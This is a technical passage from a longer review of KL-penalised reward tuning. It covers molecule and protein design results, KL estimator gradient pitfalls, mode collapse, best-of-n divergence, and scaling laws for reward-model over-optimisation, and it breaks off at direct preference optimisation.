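The gain in validity was hardly worth this loss. A program can check whether a string is valid, so a chemist could generate strings from the untuned model and discard the invalid ones. That takes 3.3 attempts per valid molecule, compared with 2.8 for the tuned model, and leaves the drug-likeness of the valid molecules unchanged. The experiment shows that a reward can shift several chemical properties at once while the model continues to write valid molecules, but the fall in QED suggests that the tuned model is a worse source of drug candidates.

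*Molecular De Novo Design through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes a similar way to tune a SMILES network, adding the reward to the reference model's log-probability for the whole molecule. In a test that rewarded molecules without sulphur, the tuned network's output matched the reference distribution more closely than that of ordinary REINFORCE. In another test, the researchers removed all close relatives of the painkiller celecoxib from the training data, and the tuned network still found that family of molecules. A prior learned from data therefore need not confine a policy to the kinds of molecule in the data, if the reward clearly favours something else.

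### The same trade-off in protein design

*ProteinZero* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared tuning with and without the penalty, which the listening study did not do. It tuned a model of about 6.6 billion parameters that takes the three-dimensional shape of a protein's backbone and writes a sequence of amino acids meant to fold into it. One part of the reward was the TM-score, which measures how closely the shape predicted for the new sequence matches the target. The other was an estimate of stability computed from the model's own probabilities.

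They used GRPO with a KL penalty of weight 0.1 and a separate term of weight 0.05 that favoured sequences with different internal representations in the network. They counted a target as a success if its designs had, on average, a predicted shape within 2 ångströms of the target and a favourable stability score from FoldX, a physics-based program that was not used in the reward. The results below are for proteins of up to 150 amino acids. Recovery is the share of positions where the design has the same amino acid as the natural protein.

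| | Success | TM-score | Recovery | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 84.45% | 0.812 | 0.574 | 0.281 |
| Full method | 90.13% | 0.867 | 0.590 | 0.306 |
| Without KL penalty | 86.41% | 0.841 | 0.564 | 0.316 |
| Without diversity term | 90.23% | 0.861 | 0.584 | 0.268 |

All of these figures are computer predictions, and Wang and colleagues tested no design in a laboratory. When AlphaFold 3 replaced the structure predictor used in training, success still rose, from 86.98% to 91.56%. The stability estimate is less well supported, because it has a correlation of about 0.6 with laboratory measurements of single mutations, whereas the tuned model redesigns entire sequences.

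Without the KL penalty, about two-thirds of the gain in success disappeared, and recovery fell below the untuned model's level. The TM-score and the stability estimate also got worse, although both were being rewarded and over-optimisation in the strict sense would have raised them. Apart from the effect of the small diversity term, the best policy without a penalty must earn at least as much reward as the best policy with one, so this run probably never came close to its optimum. Here the penalty seems to have helped the training itself, as well as preserving what the model had learned from data.

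However, the penalty did not preserve diversity. Diversity was highest in the run without the penalty, and it fell below the untuned model's level only when Wang and colleagues removed the diversity term. That term lowered the success rate by 0.1 percentage points. When they tried to promote diversity through the reward instead, the success rate dropped to 78.65%.

The protein results followed the same pattern as logP and QED when the reward covered only one quality. Training on stability alone gave a better FoldX score than the full method, but the TM-score reached only 0.831 and the success rate 85.15%, barely above the untuned model. Combining the two rewards worked better because a sequence that was stable in the wrong shape no longer scored well.

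## Choosing the divergence and computing it correctly

The KL penalty is a sum over every possible sequence, so a training program has to estimate it from sequences sampled from the policy. Some common ways of doing this give the wrong gradient, so the program optimises a different objective from the one the developer specified. Anyone comparing divergences therefore has to check first what the code computes.

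### Two estimators of the same quantity

By the chain rule, the divergence between two models over whole sequences is a sum of token-level divergences, averaged over sequences from the policy. A program could compute each token-level divergence exactly by comparing the two models' probabilities for all 50,000 tokens, but this takes a lot of memory at every position. Most programs use only the token that the policy sampled. Let w be the reference model's probability for that token divided by the policy's. The two usual estimators are

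K1 = −log w

K3 = w − 1 − log w

K1 is the log-ratio from the definition of KL divergence, so its average over the policy's samples is the divergence itself. K3 adds w − 1, which averages zero because the reference model's probabilities sum to one, so both estimators are unbiased.

Suppose the reference model gives tokens A and B a probability of 0.5 each, and the policy gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The divergence is 0.19. K1 is 0.47 when the policy samples A and −0.92 when it samples B. K3 is 0.10 for A and 0.58 for B. Both average 0.19, but K3 is never negative and its standard deviation is 0.20, compared with 0.55 for K1. K3 is usually the better choice for monitoring the divergence during training.

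### From the right estimate to the wrong gradient

Training needs the gradient of the divergence, and differentiating an unbiased estimate of the divergence does not guarantee an unbiased gradient. The policy's parameters affect the average estimate through both the estimate for each token and how often the policy samples that token. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, point out that many programs account for only one of these effects.

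A program can either subtract the estimate from the reward or add it to the loss. In the reward, the estimate is treated as a fixed number, so the gradient captures only the change in sampling. In the loss, the estimate is differentiated, and the gradient captures only the change in the estimate. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested both estimators in both places. The gradients below are for the example with A and B, with respect to the log-odds of A. The correct value is 0.22, and a positive value means that the penalty lowers the probability of A, bringing the policy back towards the reference model.

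| Estimator and place | Average gradient | What it does | Training runs by Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | 0.22 | Penalises reverse KL correctly | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | Adds only noise | Unstable in several runs |
| K3 in the reward | −0.08 | Moves the policy further away | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | 0.30 | Penalises forward KL for each token | Stable |

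K1 fails in the loss because the reference model's probability is a constant, so it disappears when the program differentiates the logarithm. Only the gradient of log π remains, and it averages zero because raising one token's probability lowers the others'. In a small simulation by Tang and Munos, the divergence grew over time with K1 in the loss.

With K3 in the reward, token B gets a larger penalty (0.58) than token A (0.10). The policy has already made B too rare, and this penalty makes it rarer still. Reward training often sharpens a distribution in this way, and the faulty penalty speeds that up.

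K3 in the loss works because differentiating w multiplies each sampled token's gradient by the ratio of the reference model's probability to the policy's. This turns an average over the policy's samples into an average over the reference model's, so the gradient is that of forward KL instead of reverse KL. Tang and Munos call the protection incidental. Adding any multiple of w − 1 to K1 leaves its average unchanged, but the multiple determines the strength of the penalty. All of the restraint therefore comes from w − 1, which Schulman introduced to reduce noise. GRPO uses K3 in the loss, and Tang and Munos name TRL and Open Instruct among the projects that such errors may affect.

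They also found that, conversely, a biased estimate can give the right gradient. Half the square of K1 is biased, giving 0.17 instead of 0.19 in the example, but differentiating it gives exactly the right gradient of 0.22.

In a long sequence, an unusual opening note can lead to many unusual notes later, so a correct penalty on the opening has to include the log-ratios of the notes that follow. A separate loss for each token omits this effect. K3 in the loss also compares the models only after prefixes that the policy generates. If the policy stops generating an opening, the loss does not penalise it for forgetting how melodies with that opening continue. The resulting gradient is not that of forward KL, or of any other standard divergence, between the models' distributions over whole sequences.

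### How much the error matters in training

Shah and colleagues trained the open language models Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 mathematics problems, with β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct. With K1 in the loss, Llama's training was unstable at every β except 0.1. With K3 in the reward, both models collapsed partly or completely at every β.

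They then compared the two stable versions on additional mathematics problems and on college physics, chemistry and biology. Each score is the average of 32 attempts per question over three training runs. At β = 0.05, K1 in the reward beat K3 in the loss by the following relative margins.

| | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.21% | 19.06% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.94% | 3.65% |

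A relative gain of 19% would raise a score of 40% to about 48%. The advantage appeared on all the tests, but the tests with the largest advantage differed between models, so the results do not show that a correct gradient helps more on unfamiliar subjects.

The comparison also varies the strength and direction of the penalty along with the accuracy of the gradient. K3 in the loss penalises a different divergence, and the same β may not restrain both policies equally. Policies trained with K3 in the loss had a lower forward divergence from the reference model, and in these experiments a weaker penalty generally gave higher scores. Some of K1's advantage may therefore come from weaker restraint. A comparison at equal divergence would show whether it does.

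Putting the same estimator in both the reward and the loss captures both effects, so even K3 then gives the correct gradient. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen this way at β = 0.1, and it also outperformed using K3 in the loss alone. This supports the argument about gradients more directly, and it means the fault is in how programs use K3 rather than in K3 itself.

In large systems, training samples often come from an older version of the policy, and then none of the four versions is exactly unbiased. Shah and colleagues tested this case on an arithmetic puzzle and mathematics problems. K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss both stabilised training that was unstable without a penalty, and K1 in the reward again scored higher on the mathematics tests. K1 in the reward is a sensible default for penalising reverse KL, and the libraries VeRL, OpenRLHF and SkyRL offer it as a setting.

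### Where "mode-seeking" applies

A mode is a region of high probability, such as one way of solving a problem. Reverse KL is "mode-seeking" and forward KL is "mass-covering" when a model cannot match its target. In the earlier example of a model too simple to produce only AA and BB, the forward KL fit covered both pairs, but half its outputs were invalid. Reverse KL is infinite if the model ever produces AB or BA, so its best fit always produces AA or always produces BB.

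GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that people have carried these labels over to reward training without checking that they still apply. The penalty measures divergence from the reference model, whereas the labels describe how a model approximates a target. With a reverse KL penalty, the target is the tilted distribution. A forward KL penalty has a different optimum:

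π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

Here Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. GX-Chen and colleagues also prove that training with this penalty does not, in general, follow the gradient of a forward KL divergence to any fixed target.

The four-sentence example shows how little the name "mass-covering" reveals about this optimum. D is the gibberish that the proxy wrongly scores highest.

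| Penalty | A | B | C | D (gibberish) | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL, β = 1 | 0.153 | 0.250 | 0.430 | 0.167 | 1.78 | 0.44 |
| Forward KL, β = 1 | 0.125 | 0.100 | 0.094 | 0.682 | 3.01 | −2.44 |
| Reverse KL, β = 0.565 | 0.024 | 0.085 | 0.317 | 0.574 | 3.01 | −1.58 |

At the same β, the forward penalty allows four times as much gibberish. The last row is a fairer comparison, because it uses a lower β for the reverse penalty so that both penalties give the same proxy reward. The forward penalty then keeps far more of A, which was common in the reference model, but still allows more gibberish. It penalises a policy heavily for abandoning common outputs but hardly at all for promoting a rare one. GX-Chen and colleagues note that, under the forward penalty, the policy can give probability to outputs that the reference model never produces, if these have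 the highest reward.

*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) explains the concentration in another way. A forward penalty has the same optimum as a reverse penalty applied to a transformed reward, and the transformation stretches differences near the top of the scale. In the example at β = 1, D's lead over C grows from 2 points to 4.9. A forward penalty is therefore a poor defence against a rare exploit that the proxy overrates.

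### Collapse in the target itself

The odds formula for the tilted distribution shows how a reverse penalty can produce narrow output even if training succeeds completely. Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference model and earn rewards of 0.95 and 0.90. At β = 0.01, the gap of 0.05 multiplies the odds by e⁵, or about 148, so the higher-reward answer gets 99.3% of their combined probability. At β = 0.05, the same gap multiplies the odds by only 2.7. GX-Chen and colleagues consider a gap of 0.1 at β = 0.001, which they describe as a common value of β. The odds are then multiplied by more than 10⁴³. A learned reward model's scores are not precise enough to justify such a strong preference.

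*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula, arguing that a KL penalty prevents collapse because every output with a non-zero probability under the reference model still has a non-zero probability after training. This is mathematically correct, but an answer with a probability of one in 10⁴³ will in practice never appear in a sample, so the output has still collapsed from a user's point of view.

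A different problem arises when every correct answer earns the same reward, usually 1 for a checkable reward. Equal rewards preserve the reference model's odds between correct answers at any β. If the reference model uses one correct method 30% of the time and another 0.3% of the time, the optimum still favours the common method by 100 to 1. Lowering β removes wrong answers but doesn't change that ratio.

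GX-Chen and colleagues consider this a failure of diversity because they want every high-reward answer to have a high probability. But if the goal is to preserve what the model learned from data, it is a success. The optimum is as varied as the reference model's correct answers, so any narrowness comes from the reference model.

Their experiment shows more collapse than the equal-reward formula predicts. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to write either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Across many values of β and several repetitions, all but one of the ordinary runs ended with a single answer. Most of these settled on 1, which the untuned model preferred, and the others on 2. The exact optimum would have kept 1 more likely than 2 in every run, so the training process must have contributed.

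A small β gives little protection against this. If a model starts with two equally likely correct answers and drops one, the penalty rises by β log 2. At β = 0.001, this lowers the objective by only 0.0007, far less than the noise in the policy gradient. The tendency for likely outputs to gain the most can then dominate. Sinha and colleagues say that a KL penalty only opposes the pressure towards collapse, while their correction to the reward is meant to remove it.

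### Changing the reward to change the odds

If two outputs differ in both reward and reference probability, β determines which one is more likely at the optimum. They are equally likely when the difference in their rewards equals β times the difference in their log-probabilities under the reference model. In a simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, one good output had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05, and another had a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −5.95. These two should be equally likely at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. In the simulation, the more likely output changed between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

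Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), uses this condition to make all good outputs equally likely. The program first sets a threshold for a good reward. In each batch, it finds the good output z that the reference model considers most probable, and gives every good output y the reward

r(z) + β [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)]

The rarer y is under the reference model, the larger its bonus. For the two correct methods with probabilities of 30% and 0.3%, the rare one's bonus is 0.046 larger at β = 0.01, which is just enough to cancel the 100-to-1 odds in favour of the common one.

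With this change, many runs on the number task produced 1 and 2 about equally often. The benefit was less clear on harder tasks. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts and scored its creative answers with a reward model not used in training. The untuned model scored 1.17 and GRPO 1.32, while MARA scored 1.45 with a reverse penalty and 1.60 with a forward one. The average number of distinct answers was 3.96 under GRPO, 4.14 under MARA with the reverse penalty and 4.62 with the forward one, with standard errors of about 0.25. By one measure, MARA's answers were no more varied in meaning than GRPO's and less varied than the untuned model's.

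In one of two drug design tasks, MARA found 4% more unique molecules that passed the lower of two reward thresholds (6,834 against 6,569). But variety fell from 67 to 59 on a measure of larger structural differences. MARA makes the probabilities of individual good outputs more equal, which does not always produce more kinds of output.

The bonus is also dangerous when the reward is wrong, because it favours the rarest outputs that pass the threshold. In the four-sentence example at β = 1, a threshold of 2 makes C and D equally likely and raises the share of gibberish from 17% to 34%. *SAGE* (2026) reshapes the reference distribution instead of the reward, but it also tries to bring out rare correct solutions, so it too depends on a reliable check.

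### When the network cannot represent the target

When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the tilted distribution approaches the filtered reference model as β falls. The filtered reference model is the distribution that results from sampling from the reference model and discarding every wrong answer. Dymetman (2026) shows in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that, among all distributions with only correct answers, it has the smallest reverse KL divergence from the reference model.

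A small β would therefore be ideal if the policy could represent the filtered model and training could find it. Dymetman uses sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, to show what happens when the policy cannot represent that model. A sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match, as they do in 9 of the 27 possible sequences. The reference model conditions its last token on both earlier ones, and about 35% of its output is valid. The policy conditions its last token only on the middle one, so it cannot directly match the last token to the first.

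The policy can still earn the full reward by always copying the previous token. At β = 0.2, the sequences 000, 111 and 222 together had 97% of the probability, and at β = 0.1, 000 alone had 97%. The policy gave almost no probability to the other six valid sequences, which together have about 49% in the filtered model. Reverse KL is accurately described as mode-seeking here, because the policy cannot match its target and reverse KL favours the compromise that most reliably produces valid sequences.

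Dymetman also fitted the same weak policy to the filtered model by forward KL. The resulting policy came much closer to the target's variety, with a forward divergence of 1.0, compared with 6.3 for the reward-trained policy at the smallest β. But only 39% of its output was valid. Forward KL cannot compensate for what the network is unable to represent, so getting both validity and variety requires a better model.

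Large language models are far more flexible than this policy, but some simple checks define filtered distributions that no ordinary next-token model can match. How often this matters in practice is unknown. In a side experiment that may be Dymetman's most useful result for someone tuning a model, training at a small β led to collapse even though the policy could represent the target. Starting from a policy already trained at a moderate β greatly reduced the problem. Lowering β in stages, while keeping the original reference model, is therefore worth trying before changing the divergence.

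### Training towards a chosen distribution

In distributional control, the developer specifies the desired distribution of outputs, such as the reference model with wrong answers filtered out, and then minimises the forward KL divergence from that distribution to the policy. Khalifa and colleagues took this approach in 2021, as Dymetman recounts, and Korbak and colleagues found it comparable to KL-penalised reinforcement learning. Unlike adding a forward KL penalty to a reward, this approach does not require the policy to cover the wrong answers, because the target distribution excludes them.

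Minimising this divergence amounts to likelihood training on samples from the target. The simplest method is to sample answers from the reference model and train on the correct ones. One can also use the policy's own samples, weighting each by its probability under the target divided by its probability under the policy. If the policy produces a correct answer a tenth as often as the target does, each occurrence gets a weight of ten. This removes the advantage that common outputs get from being sampled more often, but a few very large weights can make training noisy.

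Dymetman summarises a more recent study he co-authored, which tested divergences that lie between forward and reverse KL, with the filtered model as the target. Answers became more accurate but less varied as the divergence moved from forward towards reverse KL. No divergence was best for both accuracy and variety, as one would expect if real networks cannot match the target exactly.

In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use forward KL to preserve only what the model already does well. Before training, they sample several answers from the reference model for each prompt. If nearly all are correct, they draw one more and store it if it is correct. During training, the policy keeps learning to reproduce these stored answers, which Li and colleagues call rehearsal. On the remaining prompts, it pursues the reward with no penalty. The method also saves memory, because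 the reference model does not have to run during training.

They also tried Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and cannot exceed 0.69. This limit makes training steadier but weakens the protection. If the policy has become 100 times less likely than the reference model to produce a stored answer, the Jensen–Shannon loss pushes that answer's log-probability up only about a fiftieth as strongly as forward KL does. It therefore works better for preventing the policy from forgetting answers than for restoring forgotten ones.

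Li and colleagues tested models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and database queries. They report that both versions beat GRPO on single attempts and on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Models trained with reverse KL or with no penalty could still solve only about 85% of the problems they had solved before. These results are stronger evidence for the whole method than for the direction of KL, because the method also splits the prompts, stores only correct answers and removes the penalty from hard problems. Likelihood training on stored correct answers might help just as much alongside a reverse penalty.

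*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) builds a target distribution over each group of answers sampled during training and moves the policy towards it as an approximation to forward KL. This needs no stored answers, but the target can include only answers the policy still produces. If the share of the policy's answers that use a particular method has fallen to 1%, a group of eight includes that method about 8% of the time.

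Other evidence favours reverse KL. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), it worked better than forward KL for training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics, probably because forward KL kept the answers more random than was useful. This agrees with the results of Shah and colleagues. Both studies measured accuracy per attempt, which a method that preserves several approaches can lower while still raising the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds.

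Lambert describes a case where reverse KL also preserves old abilities better. Supervised fine-tuning fits a model to new data by forward KL, so the model has to cover those data and may take probability from what it knew before. Reward training works on the policy's own samples, so it can improve one kind of answer and leave others unchanged. This is consistent with Li and colleagues, because they compute forward KL over the old model's answers, while in Lambert's case it is computed over the new data. Which distribution the policy has to cover therefore matters more than whether the KL is forward or reverse.

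### Matching the divergence to the aim

| Aim | Suitable choice | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Keep improbable outputs rare, because the reward may be wrong | Reverse KL, with K1 in the reward and a moderate β | Fails if the proxy overrates an output enough |
| Get the most accurate single answer | Reverse KL, lowering β in stages | Variety may disappear at a small β |
| Keep the correct answers that the model already gives | Forward KL on stored correct answers | Protects only what someone stored |
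| Make rare correct answers common | A reward correction such as MARA | Also promotes rare errors that pass the check |
| Match a specified distribution | Distributional control | A weak model covers the target by adding invalid outputs |

Developers can combine a reverse penalty on new samples with rehearsal of old ones. Those who use GRPO's original loss have in effect chosen a token-level forward penalty, often without intending to. If they are mainly concerned about a flawed reward, they can move the penalty into the reward with K1, which takes only a small code change but requires choosing β again.

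## Deciding how far to optimise

After choosing a proxy reward and a divergence, a tuner still has to decide how hard to optimise, by choosing how many samples to select from, how large to make β, or when to stop training. The tuner can't base this decision on the proxy reward alone, because the proxy keeps rising after the true reward has begun to fall.

### Best-of-n and its divergence

The simplest way to optimise a proxy reward is best-of-n sampling, which needs no training. It draws n outputs from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. With n = 1 this is ordinary sampling from the reference model, and a larger n optimises harder. The model's parameters never change, so the model retains what it learned from data, but every request takes n generations.

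Its divergence from the reference model follows from a short calculation. Let F be the share of the reference model's outputs that score lower than a given output y. If y is among the n samples, it wins only if the other n − 1 all score lower, which has probability Fⁿ⁻¹. Any of the n samples could be y, so selection multiplies y's probability by nFⁿ⁻¹, and the log-ratio is log n + (n − 1) log F. For the winning output, F is the largest of n random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and its logarithm averages −1/n. The average log-ratio is therefore

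KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With natural logarithms, this gives 1.4 nats for n = 10, 3.6 for n = 100, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. Once n is large, each tenfold increase adds about 2.3 nats.

The calculation assumes that no two samples tie. If the reference model could produce only two outputs, equally often, the true divergence could never exceed log 2, or 0.69, yet the formula gives 5.9 at n = 1,000. The error is negligible for long texts, where any single output is extremely improbable. It is visible in the earlier example of four sentences, one of them gibberish that the proxy overrates:

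| n | Gibberish | KL by the formula | Exact KL | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| 7 | 6.8% | 1.09 | 0.98 | 1.92 | 1.37 |
| 16 | 14.9% | 1.84 | 1.54 | 2.27 | 1.08 |
| 64 | 47.4% | 3.17 | 2.37 | 2.95 | −0.85 |

The true reward peaks at n = 7, well above the roughly 0.78 achieved with the best KL penalty. Best-of-n does better here because it uses only the order of the scores. If the proxy scored the gibberish at 400 instead of 4, the table's probabilities would stay the same, but the tilted distribution would produce almost only gibberish. Best-of-n can multiply the probability of any output by at most n, so a rare error stays fairly rare while n is small.

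### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the founding measurement of how the true reward changes with divergence. Paying people to judge every stage of many runs would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning with PPO, and tracked the gold score.

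With d = √KL and a gold score of zero for the starting policy, two formulas fitted the results:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − bd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − b log d)

The values of α and b depend on the method and the reward model. Gao and colleagues write the second coefficient as β, but the formulas here use b to avoid confusion with the weight of the KL penalty. The coefficient is fitted to the results and is unrelated to that weight.

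The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fitted when they later ran the experiment up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has weaker support. It probably fails near the start of training, where its slope is infinite, and the researchers kept it because the alternatives fitted or extrapolated worse.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for instance, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Ordinary noise in the proxy could not have caused the fall. Suppose the proxy is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are both normally distributed with the same variance. An output that scores two points above average on the proxy is then, on average, one point above average on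 the gold score. The proxy overstates the improvement, but outputs with higher proxy scores are still better on average. This may not hold if the errors have heavy tails, meaning that extreme mistakes are more common.

The gold model is only a stand-in for human judgement. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 with a small proxy chose the correct answer, "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. Best-of-30,000 chose a description of a pothole, which the gold model scored higher, at 0.55. The curves therefore measure the proxy's errors in copying the gold model, not the labelling errors that real preference data would add.

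### Where the curves peak

The best-of-n formula has the slope α − 2bd, which is zero at

d = α/(2b), where KL = α²/(4b²) and R = α²/(4b)

The gain is back to zero at twice this distance, or four times the divergence. For reinforcement learning the slope is α − b log d − b, so the peak is at

d = exp(α/b − 1), where R = bd

and the gain disappears at e times the distance, or about 7.4 times the divergence. Dividing each formula by its peak value removes both coefficients, so the cost of stopping in the wrong place is the same whatever α and b are:

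| Divergence, compared with the peak | Share of the best gain, best-of-n | Share of the best gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 75% | 85% |
| One half | 91% | 95% |
| At the peak | 100% | 100% |
| Double | 83% | 92% |
| Four times | 0% | 61% |

A tuner who is unsure where the peak lies should therefore stop early. Stopping at half the ideal KL divergence loses 5–9% of the gain, while going to double loses 8–17% and takes the policy further from what it learned from data. Overshooting is also easy in reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so doubling the steps roughly quadruples the divergence.

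### What moves the peak

Larger reward models gave higher peaks. For reinforcement learning, α stayed nearly constant as the reward model got larger while b fell, which makes the peak higher and moves it further out.

More preference data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size predicted the labels barely better than chance. Repeating the same data didn't help much. The average loss on held-out comparisons, which is 0.693 for guessing, was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four passes. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655.

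The size of the policy made surprisingly little difference to over-optimisation. The gold score of a policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence as that of the 1.2-billion one, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. The larger policy gained less because it started from a better position. With only two sizes tested, these results are only suggestive.

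A KL budget that suits best-of-n can't be carried over to a policy trained with reinforcement learning. Lambert says in *Lecture 9* that reinforcement learning used about ten times as much KL divergence as best-of-n. Training changes many things that affect neither the proxy reward nor the gold reward, and these changes add to the KL. The proxy score is a better common scale, because the two methods had similar gold scores at similar proxy scores. Reinforcement learning had a slightly lower gold score at first but eventually reached a higher peak.

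Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the policy reached a higher proxy score at a given divergence, as the theory of the tilted distribution predicts, but its gold score at that divergence was no better. The penalty only made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, so it had the same effect as early stopping, which means ending training before the true reward falls or returning to a checkpoint saved before it fell.

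Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be particularly sensitive to training settings, and PPO already limits how fast a policy can move away from its recent versions. In the protein experiment described earlier, removing the penalty lowered even the scores that the reward measured, so the penalty did more than early stopping could have done. Combining a moderate penalty with early stopping is safer, since the only evidence against the penalty is that it was redundant in one setting.

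Collecting new comparisons during training could postpone the peak. If a tuner divides a run into k equal stages and retrains the reward model before each one, the reinforcement learning formula gains an extra term, b·d·log k. The peak would then be k times as far away and k times as high. Gao and colleagues derived the term by assuming that α and b stay constant and that distances add up across stages. They did not test it, and they expect it to fail when the stages become too short.

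### A ceiling on the gain

How much could any policy gain from a given divergence, even with a perfect reward? The identity behind the tilted distribution provides an answer. It shows that no policy can score more than β log Z on the penalised objective. Suppose that the rewards of the reference model's outputs follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Then β log Z equals μ + σ²/(2β), and a policy with divergence K satisfies

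average reward − μ ≤ βK + σ²/(2β)

This is true for every positive β, so the tightest limit comes from the β that makes the right-hand side smallest, which is σ/√(2K). Substituting it gives

gain ≤ σ√(2K)

A KL divergence of two nats allows a gain of at most two standard deviations, and a gain of four requires at least eight nats. The tilted distribution reaches this ceiling exactly when rewards are normal. Best-of-n comes close. The best of 1,000 normal draws averages 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, while the ceiling at the same divergence, 5.9 nats, is 3.44.

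This argument does not involve the proxy, so the ceiling applies to the true reward however the policy was tuned. The ceiling also limits the fitted curves. If the true reward is normally distributed and measured in standard deviations, α for best-of-n cannot exceed √2.

When rewards are not normally distributed, the proxy gain can exceed the ceiling. In the four-sentence example, the proxy reward has a standard deviation of 0.84, and at β = 0.5 the policy has a divergence of 2.87. This gives a ceiling of 2.01, but the proxy rises by 2.59 because the rare gibberish scores so far above everything else. A proxy gain above σ√(2K) is therefore a useful warning that the policy has found rare outputs with unusually high scores, which may be excellent but are more often mistakes.

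### How far the preference data can take a policy

A reward model trained on few comparisons should support less optimisation than one trained on many, but Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for this. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

for M comparisons and a divergence budget of K. The K part is the ceiling above. The log M part comes from treating tuning as a search for the best item in a long list whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. If a fraction p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt, the comparisons cover about 2pM relevant ones, and the policy knows nothing about the rest. The best of m normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean, so

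gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Aouad and colleagues also construct a case that comes within a factor of about √2 of this limit, even with noisy labels, provided there are enough of them. The labels cover every pair in a set of √(2M) responses, which is enough to find the best one. They conclude that the budget should grow in proportion to log M, because a smaller budget misses possible gains and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

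The rule describes how a budget should grow, but it can't set the budget because nobody knows p. With 30,000 comparisons, the limit is 11.0 nats if p is 1 and 6.4 nats if p is 0.01. The theory also makes the strong assumption that rewards are independent, so a comparison gives no information about responses outside it, whereas a real reward model can learn about other polite answers from one polite answer. The theory doesn't explain why the true reward falls, either. Its proxy is right on average about every response given the data, so optimising further against it adds divergence with no benefit but doesn't lower the true reward.

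The experiment that accompanies the theory is larger than Gao and colleagues' in several respects. A gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. M ranged from 600 to 300,000. For each of 128 new prompts, the researchers drew 8,192 responses from a fixed model. They optimised by best-of-n or by reweighting the sampled responses according to the tilted distribution, then recorded the highest gold gain achieved with each proxy. The table gives the share of variation (R²) that different functions of M explained.

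| Proxy, labels and method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, exact, best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, noisy, best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, noisy, best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B, exact, reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, so returns to data diminish quickly. They are much less clear on whether growth follows √log M or log M. For the 0.6B proxy, a significance test could not separate the two under any condition, and log M fitted slightly better with noisy labels. For the two larger proxies, √log M fitted better when labels were exact. The two functions are hard to tell apart because log M only doubles, from 6.4 to 12.6, while M grows 500-fold, and over that range √log M is almost a linear function of log M.

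Aouad and colleagues' results are also limited as a guide to tuning, because they trained no policy and only selected or reweighted samples from a fixed model. They fitted the height of the peak but not the divergence at which it occurred, so the advice to let the budget grow with log M rests on the theory. They increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so some of the benefit may come from more varied prompts.

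Even so, the rule gives a reasonable sense of scale. Ten times as much data adds 2.3 nats to log M. Given the gap between the theory's two bounds, that supports about 1.2 to 2.3 more nats of optimisation, or an n 3 to 10 times as large.

### Preference training without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on human comparisons directly, so there is no separate proxy score to watch. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it by turning the formula for the tilted distribution around. If a policy π is the optimum for some reward, that reward must be

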